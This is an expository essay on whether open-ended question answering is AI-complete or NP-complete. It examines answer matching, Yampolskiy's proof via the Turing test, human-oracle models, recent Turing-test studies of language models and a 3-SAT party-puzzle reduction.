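# Whether open-ended question answering is computationally hard, and why checking an answer against a known one is easier

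## The tasks being compared and the terms needed to compare them

Question answering (QA) is the task of producing a correct answer to a question asked in ordinary language. Researchers use it to test language models. When there are thousands of answers, a program called a checker usually marks them. It compares each candidate answer, typically a model's output, with a reference answer that the test's makers recorded in advance as correct.

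A common defence of using a modest program to mark the work of a stronger one makes two claims. The first is that answering open-ended questions is as hard as any problem in AI, or at least NP-complete. The second is that comparing an answer with a known correct one is much simpler. The extreme version of the first claim uses the term "AI-complete", which Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with NP-complete, according to *AI-Complete*, by Alex_Altair and Costanza R. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes the second claim in almost the same words. In that study, language models graded solutions to rewritten problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The paper argues that a grader with the reference answer "need not search the solution space", so a model too weak to solve a Putnam problem can still judge reliably whether two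 formulations agree.

Checkers produce benchmark scores. *AutoVerifier* (2026) notes that they also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from whether its final answers are marked right. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) points out that small marking errors can reverse the ranking of two similar models, and that a model trained on wrong marks performs worse.

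*Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024) proposes comparing answers by textual entailment, which means deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. It acknowledges that theorists regard entailment, like open question answering, as AI-complete. If both tasks are AI-complete, that label cannot show that comparing answers is easier than producing them. Showing this requires exact definitions of both tasks.

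### Two senses of "open-ended"

"Open-ended" can describe the form of the answer. *Grover's Algorithm for Question Answering* (2021) uses it this way to distinguish questions that begin with "who", "why" or "what" from closed questions, which take a yes or a no. "Open-ended" can also describe the subject matter, for which the usual term is "open-domain". The survey *Conversational Question Answering* (2021) contrasts open-domain systems with closed-domain ones, which draw on a smaller set of questions and transfer less well to new material.

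A question can be open in one sense without being open in the other. A four-option quiz on every school subject is open in subject but closed in form, while a written comprehension test on one page of text is open in form but closed in subject. From here on, "open-ended question" means one that is open in both senses, with a free-text answer and a subject that could be anything. Both kinds of openness add difficulty, because free text allows an enormous number of possible answers and an unlimited subject means that a solver might need an enormous amount of knowledge.

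### Four tasks

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses Q for the question and A_Q for the set of all its correct answers, drawn from the finite-length strings a model could output. The candidate answer is r, and the reference answer is a, a member of A_Q. Marking r correctly means deciding whether it is also in A_Q.

A_Q is usually large, even when the question has only one answer in the everyday sense. For example, the answer to "What is the smaller prime factor of 2021?" is 43, but A_Q also contains "forty-three" and "It's 43, because 43 × 47 = 2021".

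| Task | What goes in | What comes out | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Q | any member of A_Q | find 43 |
| Reference-free verification | Q and r | yes if r is in A_Q, otherwise no | judge "forty-three" from the question alone |
| Answer matching | Q, r and a | yes if r says the same as a, given Q | compare "forty-three" with 43 |
| Discrimination | Q and a list that contains one correct answer | that correct answer | choose from 37, 41, 43 and 53 |

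A solver can generate the smallest prime factor of 2021 by dividing 2021 by each prime in turn. The first thirteen primes leave a remainder, and the fourteenth, 43, gives exactly 47. Someone verifying "forty-three" without a reference needs only to divide 2021 by 43, then check that 43 and 47 are both prime and that 43 is the smaller. The last check is needed to reject 47, which is also a prime factor of 2021.

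Matching involves no arithmetic on 2021. The matcher has to recognize that "forty-three" and 43 name the same number, and this would be no harder if the question concerned a number of 400 digits. Unlike verification, which tests whether r is correct, matching tests whether r agrees with a, so it depends on the answer key. If the key mistakenly had 47, a perfect matcher would reject the right answer.

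In discrimination, one option is guaranteed to be right, so a solver who rules out three of the four can stop. Poorly chosen options make the task even easier. If the question asks for a prime factor of 2021 and the options are 40, 42, 43 and 44, the solver can pick 43 without dividing 2021 by anything, because it is the only prime.

Matching tests whether two answers are equivalent, so answer equivalence needs its own definition. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, gave human raters the question, a passage from Wikipedia, the reference answer and the candidate. The raters first said whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If it was not, they said whether it could replace the reference and still convey at least the same information to the person asking, without omitting anything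 important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. If it could not, they said whether it omitted something important and whether it added something misleading or excessive.

"At least" makes this a one-way relation, so "equivalence" is a slight misnomer. Li and colleagues, who took their marking rules from quiz competitions, give the example of a question asking where the Eiffel Tower is. "Europe" is marked wrong if the reference answer is "France", but "France" is marked right if the reference is "Europe", because the rules allow extra detail that contradicts nothing.

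The definition also includes "given Q" because a matcher may need the question to determine whether two answers are equivalent. *AutoVerifier* gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact computation but may count as the same answer in an applied problem that expects a rounded value.

### Measuring difficulty by growth

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem in this sense is a family of questions, each called an instance. For example, "What is the smallest prime factor of 2021?" is an instance of the problem of finding the smallest prime factor of any whole number above 1. Theorists measure how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input, which here is the number of digits.

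Factoring a number of n digits by trial division can take roughly 10 to the power n/2 divisions, so two more digits mean ten times the work. For 44 digits that is about 10²² divisions, or more than 300,000 years at a billion a second. A single long division of 44-digit numbers takes a couple of thousand operations on digits, because the number of operations grows roughly as n². An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, and theorists treat such algorithms as quick and all others as slow. There are much faster ways to factor than trial division, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

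Finding a factor is a search problem, because the output is an object. A decision problem has only yes or no as its output, as in "Does 2021 have a prime factor no greater than 40?" The best-known complexity classes contain only decision problems, so anyone placing question answering in one of them must first convert it to yes-or-no form. Sometimes this takes only a few questions. The smaller factor of 2021 must lie between 2 and 44, so six yes-or-no questions, each halving the range, are enough to find it. *Grover's Algorithm for Question Answering* describes a cruder conversion, in which "Who talks?" becomes "Does Alice talk?", "Does Bob talk?" and so on through the possible names. That works for four names, but there are far too many possible free-text answers to try one at a time.

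### P, NP and certificates

P is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a polynomial-length string that a polynomial-time algorithm can use to confirm the answer.

In the subset-sum problem, for example, the task is to decide whether some of a given set of integers add up to zero. For −7, −3, −2, 5 and 8, the correct output is yes, and the certificate is the subset −3, −2, 5. Finding it by brute force means trying up to 31 subsets. With fifty integers there are more than a thousand trillion subsets, but checking a proposed one still takes a single sum. The definition doesn't require a certificate when the correct output is no, and nobody knows a kind of certificate for showing that no subset works that is short and quick to check in every case.

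A certificate differs from a reference answer because it lets a sceptic check the answer by calculation, without trusting anyone. A reference answer only records that somebody considered that answer correct, and on its own it may prove nothing.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that solves a problem quickly can confirm a yes answer by solving the problem again. No one has proved whether the two classes are equal (the P versus NP question), but most theorists expect that they differ.

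NP is a class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and its definition doesn't imply that checking is easier than solving for every task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a puzzle that takes long to solve but moments to check. He also lists tasks without this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested language models as verifiers, includes matrix multiplication and factual recall among the tasks where checking is no easier than solving. Matrix multiplication is a poor example, because Rūsiņš Freivalds found a randomised test in the 1970s that checks a product faster than any known method computes it. Factual recall is a better example, because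 someone who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso can't confirm that it is Ouagadougou.

### Reductions, hardness and completeness

Theorists compare the difficulty of problems by reduction. Reducing problem A to problem B means translating every instance of A, in polynomial time, into an instance of B with the same answer. Any quick method for B then yields a quick method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A looser kind of reduction lets a program for A call a solver for B several times and do some work in between. Chandak and colleagues compare their four tasks in the spirit of this looser kind, asking whether a hypothetical perfect solver for one task could be used to solve another.

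A reduction is evidence that a problem is hard only if it reduces another hard problem to that one. For example, primality testing reduces to factoring, because anyone who can find a number's smallest prime factor can test whether the number is prime by checking whether that factor is the number itself. This reduction doesn't show whether factoring is hard, because primality testing has a polynomial-time algorithm and is therefore easy.

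A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP, which limits how hard it can be. The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, is NP-hard, but no algorithm solves it, so it is not in NP and cannot be NP-complete. People often use "NP-complete" casually to mean only "very hard", ignoring the requirement that the problem be in NP. Calling question answering NP-complete would imply, among other things, that every yes answer has a short proof that a machine can check quickly.

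### Worst case and typical case

These classes describe the worst case. If P and NP differ, a proof that a problem is NP-hard rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every instance correctly. The proof doesn't show how many instances are difficult, and most may be easy. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a single division solves half the instances of the smallest-factor problem. The number 2021 looks harder, but it is easy to factor once someone notices that it equals 45² − 2², or (45 − 2) × (45 + 2).

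A single question has no complexity class, and neither does a benchmark, since a lookup table could answer any finite list of questions. Claims about typical difficulty, unlike worst-case claims, require specifying which questions occur and how often.

### Lack of time and lack of information

A solver may also fail because it lacks information, which more computing cannot supply. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures this with a "reliability ceiling", I(X; Y) / H(Y), where X is the input and Y is the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output in bits, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. Suppose a user asks an assistant what she had for breakfast, and eight breakfasts are equally likely. H(Y) is 3 bits, and the request removes none of that uncertainty, so the ceiling is 0. For the factoring problem, the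 ceiling is 1 because the number determines its smallest factor. This is true even for a 600-digit product of two large primes, even if finding the factor would take centuries. Majumdar accepts that such an output may be intractable to compute, so the ceiling and the complexity classes measure different things.

Majumdar divides the shortfall below 1 into two parts. One is resolvable, meaning that the missing facts exist and somebody could supply them, for instance by retrieving a document. The breakfast question is an example. Without a reference answer, a verifier cannot judge the candidate "porridge" however long it runs, but if the reference answer is "porridge", matching the two is trivial.

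The other part is subjective, as when the right output depends on a reader's taste. Majumdar proves that in such cases no fixed yes-or-no verifier given only the input and output can always be right, because the set of acceptable outputs changes with the evaluator. In the notation above, Q no longer determines A_Q. Generation and reference-free verification then have no definite target until someone decides whose judgement counts, and a matcher can check only whether the candidate agrees with the person who wrote the reference.

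## The argument that question answering is AI-complete

In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research (2015) wanted to measure progress towards a program that can hold a conversation. Because conversations are hard to mark automatically, they proposed using questions, whose answers a program can mark fairly easily. They argued that little is lost this way, because a question can express "more or less any task one can think of". Translating a sentence becomes "What is this sentence in French?", and choosing a chess move becomes "What is White's best move?" A system that could answer every question could therefore do any task that can be put as a question.

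Weston and colleagues restricted every answer to a single word or a list of words so that answers could be marked by comparing strings. This excludes much of what question answering can cover, such as "Summarise this report", which no single word answers. Because their tests avoid the problem of deciding whether two free-text answers agree, the ease of marking them is not evidence that matching answers is easy in general.

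### The bAbI tasks

Weston and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, known as bAbI, each meant to isolate one skill. The first three require the reader to find the one, two or three sentences that give the answer. For example, if John is in the playground and John picked up the football, the football is in the playground. Two more depend on who did what to whom. "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" contain the same words but have different answers. The rest cover yes-or-no questions, counting, lists, negation, uncertainty (the answer can be "maybe"), pronouns (two tasks), joint subjects, the order of events, deduction, induction, the positions of coloured shapes, relative size, finding a route between rooms, and motives, such as why John went to the kitchen (he was hungry).

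A simulation produces each question together with its answer. It works like a text adventure game, in which characters walk between locations and pick up, hand over and drop objects. One run might consist of the commands "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football". A simple grammar turns these into English sentences with varied verbs. The program tracks where everything is, so it can generate the question "Where is the football?" and look up the answer. Similarly, someone who multiplies two primes and asks a friend to factor the result already knows the answer, because they built the question from it.

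The simulated world is tiny, with a vocabulary of 150 words and typically four characters, six locations and three objects per task. Weston and colleagues gave each system 1,000 training questions per task and counted a task as passed if the system reached 95% accuracy, a threshold they call arbitrary.

| System | Extra help in training | Mean accuracy | Tasks passed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier, which guesses from short runs of words | none | 34% | 0 |
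| LSTM, a neural network that reads the story in order | none | 49% | 0 |
| Memory Network, which picks out two relevant sentences and then an answer | the relevant sentences, marked | 75% | 7 |
| Structured SVM, a classical language-processing pipeline | the relevant sentences, marked, and outside language tools | 79% | 11 |
| Extended Memory Network, which can use more sentences and word order | the relevant sentences, marked | 93% | 16 |

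The comparison is uneven, because the bottom three systems learned from examples that marked which sentences mattered. The best system failed at counting, lists, positions and routes. More training questions fixed counting and lists, but even 10,000 did not fix positions and routes. Weston and colleagues attribute this to the network's lack of a general search procedure.

At the end of 2016, Mikael Henaff, Weston and others described a Recurrent Entity Network that passed all 20 tasks with 10,000 training questions for each, but was nowhere near able to hold a conversation. Weston and colleagues had anticipated this in 2015, when they called the tasks prerequisites. A system that fails one lacks a skill, but it could pass them all and still be far from general reasoning.

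The term "AI-complete" appears only in their title. They don't define it, prove that anything is AI-complete, or mention NP-completeness. Yet Bulian and colleagues, in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, cite the paper for the statement that QA is NP-complete "under some assumptions", which they don't specify, and add that checking an answer against a known true one is significantly simpler. They use this only to support a conjecture about why their small trained classifier marked answers so well. The most likely explanation is that somebody read "AI-complete" as "NP-complete". The citation doesn't help to establish whether QA is NP-complete for some other reason.

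Weston and colleagues offer the argument from breadth, which shows that answering all questions is at least as hard as any task that a question can express. Concluding from this that question answering is AI-complete requires a definition of "AI-complete".

### From slang to a research topic

Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. In a 1987 dissertation, Erik Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem, meaning that solving any one of them would solve all the others. By 1991 the term was in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. In 2012 Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, quoted the entry, according to which solving such a problem presupposes human-level AI and the problem is "in other words, just too hard".

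Of these two early uses, only Mueller's resembles a reduction in complexity theory, because it is about what people could do with a solver, however they had built it. The Jargon File entry is about building the solver, which would have to contain general intelligence.

Stuart Shapiro's *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1992) named four AI-complete areas and gave an argument for each. Understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. Knowledge representation and reasoning together suffice for general intelligence. Vision qualifies if "interpreting" an image is defined broadly enough. Problem solving qualifies because every area of AI consists of problems to solve. Weston and colleagues applied this last argument, the argument from breadth, to questions more than twenty years later. All four arguments depend on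 defining the area as broadly as possible.

On a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, proposed that a problem is AI-complete if the methods for building a solver for it would also work for building a solver for any problem requiring intelligence. He pointed out that this differs from a reduction, because the first solver need not be of any direct use on the second problem. His clearest negative example was noughts and crosses, which programs play perfectly using methods that give no clue about how to produce original mathematics. Shipman (2007), in the same discussion, called the game behind the Turing test "practically the definition of AI-complete". In that test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

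John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the notion of AI-completeness worthwhile even though nobody had proved any problem AI-complete (McCarthy, 2007, *AI-completeness*). He suggested as a candidate the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. No algorithm can do this in every case. Shipman replied that the problem is AI-hard, but that it could be AI-complete only if humans can compute things that computers can't. He assumed that an AI-complete problem must be one that humans can solve. Later definitions kept that condition, which causes much of the trouble with question answering.

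### A human inside the machine

A formal definition needs some way of stating what humans can do. Luis von Ahn and colleagues made an early attempt in 2003 while designing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. They described an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them and a function that gives the answers. They counted a problem as hard if no current program solved enough instances in the time allowed and the AI community agreed that it would be hard to find one that did. Yampolskiy remarks that this makes hardness a matter of consensus.

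Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, extended the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, to include a person. Their human-assisted Turing machine can consult a human oracle, an imagined subroutine that returns a human's answer. The simplest version represents the human as a set of yes-or-no problems, each of which she answers in a single step. Other versions give each problem a function for how long she takes, a probability that she is right, or a measure of how much better she does when paid.

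In this model, the difficulty of a task is a pair of numbers, one for the human's work and one for the machine's. Reading printed text takes a fixed amount of human work and a polynomial amount of machine work. A conversation of n sentences takes human work proportional to n if the human remembers what has gone before. If the human forgets, the machine must resend the whole transcript each time, so the human reads 1 + 2 + … + n sentences in total. For a conversation of twenty sentences, the human reads 210 sentences instead of 20.

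The pair shows how much of a task still depends on a person, which is much more informative than the label "AI-complete". Researchers could therefore use it to measure progress in automating the task, which Shahaf and Amir gave as one of their aims.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy used human oracles to define AI-completeness by analogy with NP-completeness. He calls a problem an AI problem if a human oracle can solve it. An AI problem is AI-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every other AI problem into it. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not humans can solve it. He also defined AI-easy problems, which a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could call on a solver for some AI problem.

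His argument that QA is AI-complete goes by way of the Turing test:

1. Humans can pass a Turing test, because it asks only for human-like performance. The test is therefore an AI problem.
2. Take any other problem that humans can solve, and write its input and its output as strings of text. The interrogator can use the input as a question and treat the output as the expected reply. Copying a string is quick, so every AI problem reduces to the Turing test, which makes the test AI-complete.
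3. Human oracles can answer questions at a human level by definition. QA is therefore an AI problem.
4. A machine with access to a QA solver can take the Turing test by turning each of the interrogator's remarks into a question and sending back the solver's answer. The Turing test therefore reduces to QA. Since every AI problem reduces to the test, every AI problem reduces to QA.

The fourth step has a condition attached. An interrogator might mention that her sister has moved to Lyon and later ask which country the sister lives in. A solver that sees only the later question can't answer it, so questions have to be able to carry the earlier conversation. Without this, Yampolskiy writes, even the machines of his day could solve the problem, and he gives the example of Watson, the IBM system that was beating champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

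That remark conflicts with his second step, which packs any problem humans can solve into a single question. A self-contained question can include a whole conversation or a long description of an engineering problem, but Watson could handle only short trivia questions. The proof requires that questions can be long and contain anything, so it doesn't apply to the many QA benchmarks that consist of short factual questions.

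### Which questions count

Yampolskiy argues that computer programming, unlike QA, is AI-hard but not AI-complete, because humans can't complete every programming assignment. He gives the example of "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which they might not manage.

The same reasoning applies to questions. Nobody can answer "What is the smallest prime factor of this number?" for every 600-digit number, or "Will this program ever stop?" for every program. QA in the ordinary sense, giving a correct answer to any question, therefore fails the first half of the definition, so it may be AI-hard but is not AI-complete. Yampolskiy classifies QA as AI-complete by considering only question answering at a human level, and programming would qualify under the same restriction.

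A defender can accept this. Nearly everyone who calls QA AI-complete has human-level performance in mind, and Alex_Altair and Costanza R observe that people tend to frame such problems at that level, though there may be many problems that AI systems can solve and humans can't. AI-hardness would also be enough for an argument about checkers, which requires only that answering is hard. But the restriction also makes step 3 true by stipulation, so it provides no information about questions.

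### Whose abilities the oracle has

Yampolskiy describes two human oracles. HumanBest can compute anything that any human mind can compute, and HumanAverage gives the average decision of all human minds. One part of the proof requires HumanBest, and another requires something closer to HumanAverage.

If only a few specialists could prove a theorem, proving it counts as human-solvable only when the oracle is HumanBest. But the person in a Turing test is usually an ordinary person, who would say that she has no idea, and a machine can pass by saying the same. Reducing theorem proving to the Turing test then produces "no idea" instead of a proof. Passing the test can also require a wrong answer. In Alan Turing's 1950 paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about half a minute before replying 105621, which is 100 too low.

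The best reply is to use one oracle throughout. With HumanAverage the proof is consistent, but "AI-complete" means only "as hard as anything a typical person can do", which leaves out most specialist questions. With HumanBest the machine has to match the best expert on each question, a much harder test than the one Turing described. QA works better than the Turing test here because a questioner can ask either for a proof or for what a typical person would say. Yampolskiy himself uses the "typical person" wording when he reduces the Turing test to programming. His argument would have been better if it had started from QA and left out the Turing test.

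What each oracle can solve changes over time, whereas a problem's membership in NP does not. "Write a program to pass Turing Test" may have been beyond every human, and so beyond HumanBest, in 2012, but engineers have since written programs that pass at least a five-minute version of the test.

### Whether "polynomial time" means anything

Polynomial time is defined for inputs that can grow without limit, but a person can read only a limited amount. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would read about seven billion words in eighty years. There are finitely many questions of up to that length, so in principle a finite table could hold the answers to all of them. A machine with the table would answer any of them in polynomial time.

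The definition then fails, because the algorithm that converts one problem into another could also use the table. Take any yes-or-no problem that humans can solve. The algorithm looks up the answer, then outputs a noughts-and-crosses position that the next player can win if the answer is yes, and one that she can't win if it is no. Deciding who can win at noughts and crosses would therefore be AI-complete, which is absurd. Yampolskiy rules out chess because a standard board can encode only a limited amount of information, but a human reader can also take in only a limited amount, though a far larger one.

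The obvious defence is that real computers are also finite and theorists ignore this, so they can also imagine a person with unlimited time, paper and patience. Nobody could build the table anyway, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

But this goes too far in the other direction, because such a person could carry out any algorithm by hand. She could therefore solve every problem a computer can solve, and no problem is complete for a class that large. Suppose one were, and some algorithm solved it within some time limit. Every other computable problem would reduce to it in polynomial time, so a single, somewhat larger limit would cover them all on long enough inputs. The time hierarchy theorem rules this out, because it shows that for any computable time limit, some computable problems take longer.

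A workable definition has to lie between the two, with an idealised person whose time grows in some fixed proportion to the length of the question. Shahaf and Amir's version with a time function allows for this. Someone still has to choose the time limit, and a five-minute oracle defines a very different set of AI problems from a five-year one. Chow noted later in the 2007 discussion that people translate a text in hours but take years over great novels and first-rate mathematics, often working as a community.

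### Whether completeness comes too cheaply

Step 2 of the proof adds almost nothing. If an AI problem is any task in which a human can turn an input string into an output string, it is already a question with an answer. QA then includes every AI problem by definition, and the Turing test is unnecessary. This restates the argument from breadth in more formal language.

NP has a complete problem that is nearly as easy to prove complete as question answering. The problem is to decide, given a program, an input and a time limit, whether some certificate would make the program accept within the limit. This is NP-complete almost by definition, and theorists don't object to it. They learned much more when Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, because formulas don't mention programs. Richard Karp then extended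 the result to 21 problems, many of them on topics such as graphs and scheduling. A defender of AI-completeness can say that question answering is the easy first example and that the interesting reductions come afterwards.

Few reductions from question answering (QA) to other problems have followed. Yampolskiy reduces QA to speech understanding by having text-to-speech software read the question aloud. The reduction is valid, but it only changes the question from text to speech, since the speech system still has to answer it. He lists machine translation, foreign policy and a dozen or so other problems as likely candidates and leaves the proofs to others.

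For translation, at least, a reduction is easy to sketch. An English text could state that Mary won the prize if 2021 is prime and that John won it otherwise, and then mention "the winner". French uses *la gagnante* for a woman and *le gagnant* for a man, so a translator that always chose correctly would have to work out whether 2021 is prime. Other yes-or-no questions could replace this one, so perfect translation is at least as hard as answering any of them. But translators almost never see such a sentence, and one who did would probably write *le gagnant* without checking whether 2021 is prime. A program could translate ordinary text very well and still be useless for answering questions this way. Such reductions concern the hardest possible inputs, while people who call a practical task AI-complete are usually thinking of typical ones.

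### Whether a conversation has one correct output

The oracle in Yampolskiy's illustration is a function that returns one string for each input. But a question like "How was your weekend?" has many suitable replies, and averaging them wouldn't produce a suitable reply. He acknowledges that AI problems often have several acceptable answers and suggests replacing the average with an aggregate of many people's judgments. That may work for numerical estimates, such as the weight of an ox, but it is unclear what it would mean for small talk.

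A better approach, from complexity theory, is to treat the task as a search problem in which any member of A_Q, the set of correct answers, is acceptable. The proof still holds with this change, provided that something determines which answers belong to A_Q.

In the Turing test, the interrogator judges the answers, and interrogators disagree. Shieber's (2007) *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* offers a more suitable model. In an interactive proof, a questioner asks someone who claims an ability a series of unpredictable questions, and the questioner's confidence grows with each good answer. Success is then probabilistic, and no single reply has to be the right one. Shahaf and Amir's oracle that answers correctly with a given probability would fit this model. Yampolskiy mentions that the test can take this form, but his proof still treats each reply as an expected output. Repairing the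 proof would require stating how many questions the interrogator asks and how often she may be wrong. Both figures have varied widely in actual Turing tests.

### What the thesis implied, and what happened

If solving an AI-complete problem takes general intelligence, according to the Jargon File entry's definition, no machine should master one much before the others. Translation is a clear counterexample. Yampolskiy and Shipman both listed it as a candidate, though Shipman required the machine to match a top-rank human translator on any text. Neural networks were translating everyday text well by the late 2010s, when no program could hold a general conversation or do original mathematics. Defenders can point out that those translations fell short of Shipman's standard, but most professional translators don't meet it either.

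The sceptics were largely right about games. In 2007 Chow conjectured that no two-player strategy game that humans can comfortably play is AI-complete, even though the best Go programs were then, in his words, "still hopelessly bad". Nine years later AlphaGo, which could only play Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

The most direct evidence comes from the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a human-like persona. LLaMa-3.1 with the same instructions scored 56%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the real people. GPT-4o, included as a baseline, scored 21%, and ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program from the 1960s, scored 23%. According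 to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026), the study appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026, and GPT-5 also passed.

Turing predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would make the right identification no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a forecast, not the test's pass mark. Interrogators questioning GPT-4.5 were right only 27% of the time.

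Results vary with the set-up. *Who are you?* describes earlier games in which GPT-4, with its best instructions, passed as human 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for actual humans. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for the person. Participants took more than five minutes, and Temtsin suggests that short limits explain the earlier successes. They may, but GPT-4 is also older than GPT-4.5, so time isn't the only difference. A later test in Finnish, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), required at least three rounds of questions before a verdict. A language model passed, even though 83% of the participants used such models at least once a month and so had some idea of what to look for.

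Taken literally, Yampolskiy's theorem implies that anything that passes the Turing test can solve every problem that humans can solve. GPT-4.5 passed, but it clearly couldn't do that. This doesn't refute the theorem, because its second step lets the interrogator pose any human-solvable problem and wait for the answer, while these participants had a few minutes of typing. The importance of the persona also suggests that they were judging style at least as much as ability. A five-minute chat with a stranger is not an AI-complete problem, and passing as human in one is weak evidence that a system can solve problems that are.

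In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including image captioning, word association and predicting where people look in a picture. They found that AI systems were getting closer to humans. These tests measure imitation, though, and imitating a typical person's caption is easier than writing the best one.

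Yampolskiy also lists judging a Turing test as a probable AI-complete problem, a suggestion he credits to Shahaf and Amir. Machines have done worse at judging the test than at passing it. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots tried to tell people from AI systems and identified only three of the AI participants in 98 tests. If both tasks were AI-complete in the practical sense, chatbots that can pass as human should also be able to spot one another. The result also conflicts with the common intuition that judging a performance is easier than giving one.

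Chow's definition has held up better than Yampolskiy's. It depends on whether the methods behind one solver carry over to others, and the methods behind conversational systems largely have. Training a large neural network to predict text, then training it further on feedback, produced systems that chat, and the same approach produced systems that translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, without anyone first converting those problems into Turing tests. Harris (2007), in *AI-completeness*, had objected in the same mailing-list discussion that offering a very large neural network as the solution to an AI-complete problem seemed like cheating.

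## Whether question answering is NP-complete, or harder

The difficulty of question answering depends on which questions people may ask. Some families of questions have fast algorithms, some are NP-complete, some are provably outside NP, and some cannot be solved by any algorithm. If question answering is NP-complete "under some assumptions", as Bulian and colleagues wrote, those assumptions must restrict the questions.

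The easiest questions to classify have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information needed to work it out, so the only difficulty is computation.

### A party puzzle

Researchers usually show that a problem is NP-hard by reducing 3-SAT to it. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls 3-SAT "the prototypical NP-complete problem" in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

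Plain English can express any such list. Suppose a host is deciding which of Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev to invite to a party, and four relatives who are coming anyway each have a wish:

- Her mother wants Ann to come, or Ben to come, or Cara to come.
- Her father wants Ann to stay away, or Ben to stay away, or Dev to come.
- Her aunt wants Ann to stay away, or Cara to come, or Dev to stay away.
- Her uncle wants Ben to stay away, or Cara to stay away, or Dev to stay away.

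A relative is happy if at least one of the three things happens. Can every wish be met?

The answer is yes, because the host can invite Ann alone. The mother is satisfied because Ann is invited, the father and the uncle because Ben isn't, and the aunt because Dev isn't. Of the sixteen possible guest lists, each wish rules out two, and no two wishes rule out the same list, so eight would work.

A simple program can turn any 3-SAT formula into a puzzle like this in polynomial time, with one name for each variable, one sentence for each clause, and the question at the end. The correct answer is yes exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies the formula. Since every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, every problem in NP also reduces to answering party puzzles. QA is therefore NP-hard, and so is any narrower set of questions that includes all the party puzzles.

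The puzzles by themselves are also in NP, because a guest list is a certificate that anyone can check by reading the wishes once. Answering party questions is therefore NP-complete.

Suppose each of a host's relatives makes requests about three different people, asking for each to be invited or left out, and is satisfied if at least one request is met. Each relative rules out an eighth of the possible guest lists, so the host can always satisfy seven relatives or fewer. Eight relatives can be impossible to satisfy together if each makes a different one of the eight possible combinations of requests about Ann, Ben and Cara. Small puzzles like these are easy to solve, but with a hundred possible guests there are about 10³⁰ lists, too many to try.

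Requiring a free-text answer adds little difficulty here. Someone who could always answer "Can every wish be met?" could also answer "Whom should I invite?" She would add the condition that Ann must come and ask the first question again. If the answer was still yes, she would invite Ann, and otherwise she would leave her out. Repeating this for each person would take about a hundred extra questions for a hundred possible guests.

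### Questions that go beyond NP

A guest list proves that a yes answer is right. For a no answer, as in the subset-sum problem, there is no known certificate that is always short and quick to check. If a thousand wishes include the eight contradictory ones about Ann, Ben and Cara, pointing to those eight proves the party impossible. But most theorists doubt that every impossible party has a certificate that is short and quick to check.

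This matters because anyone can turn the no into a yes by asking "Is it impossible to meet every wish?" Reversed questions like this belong to a class called co-NP. A general question answerer must handle both wordings, and if a set of questions that included both were in NP, NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most theorists expect that the two classes differ.

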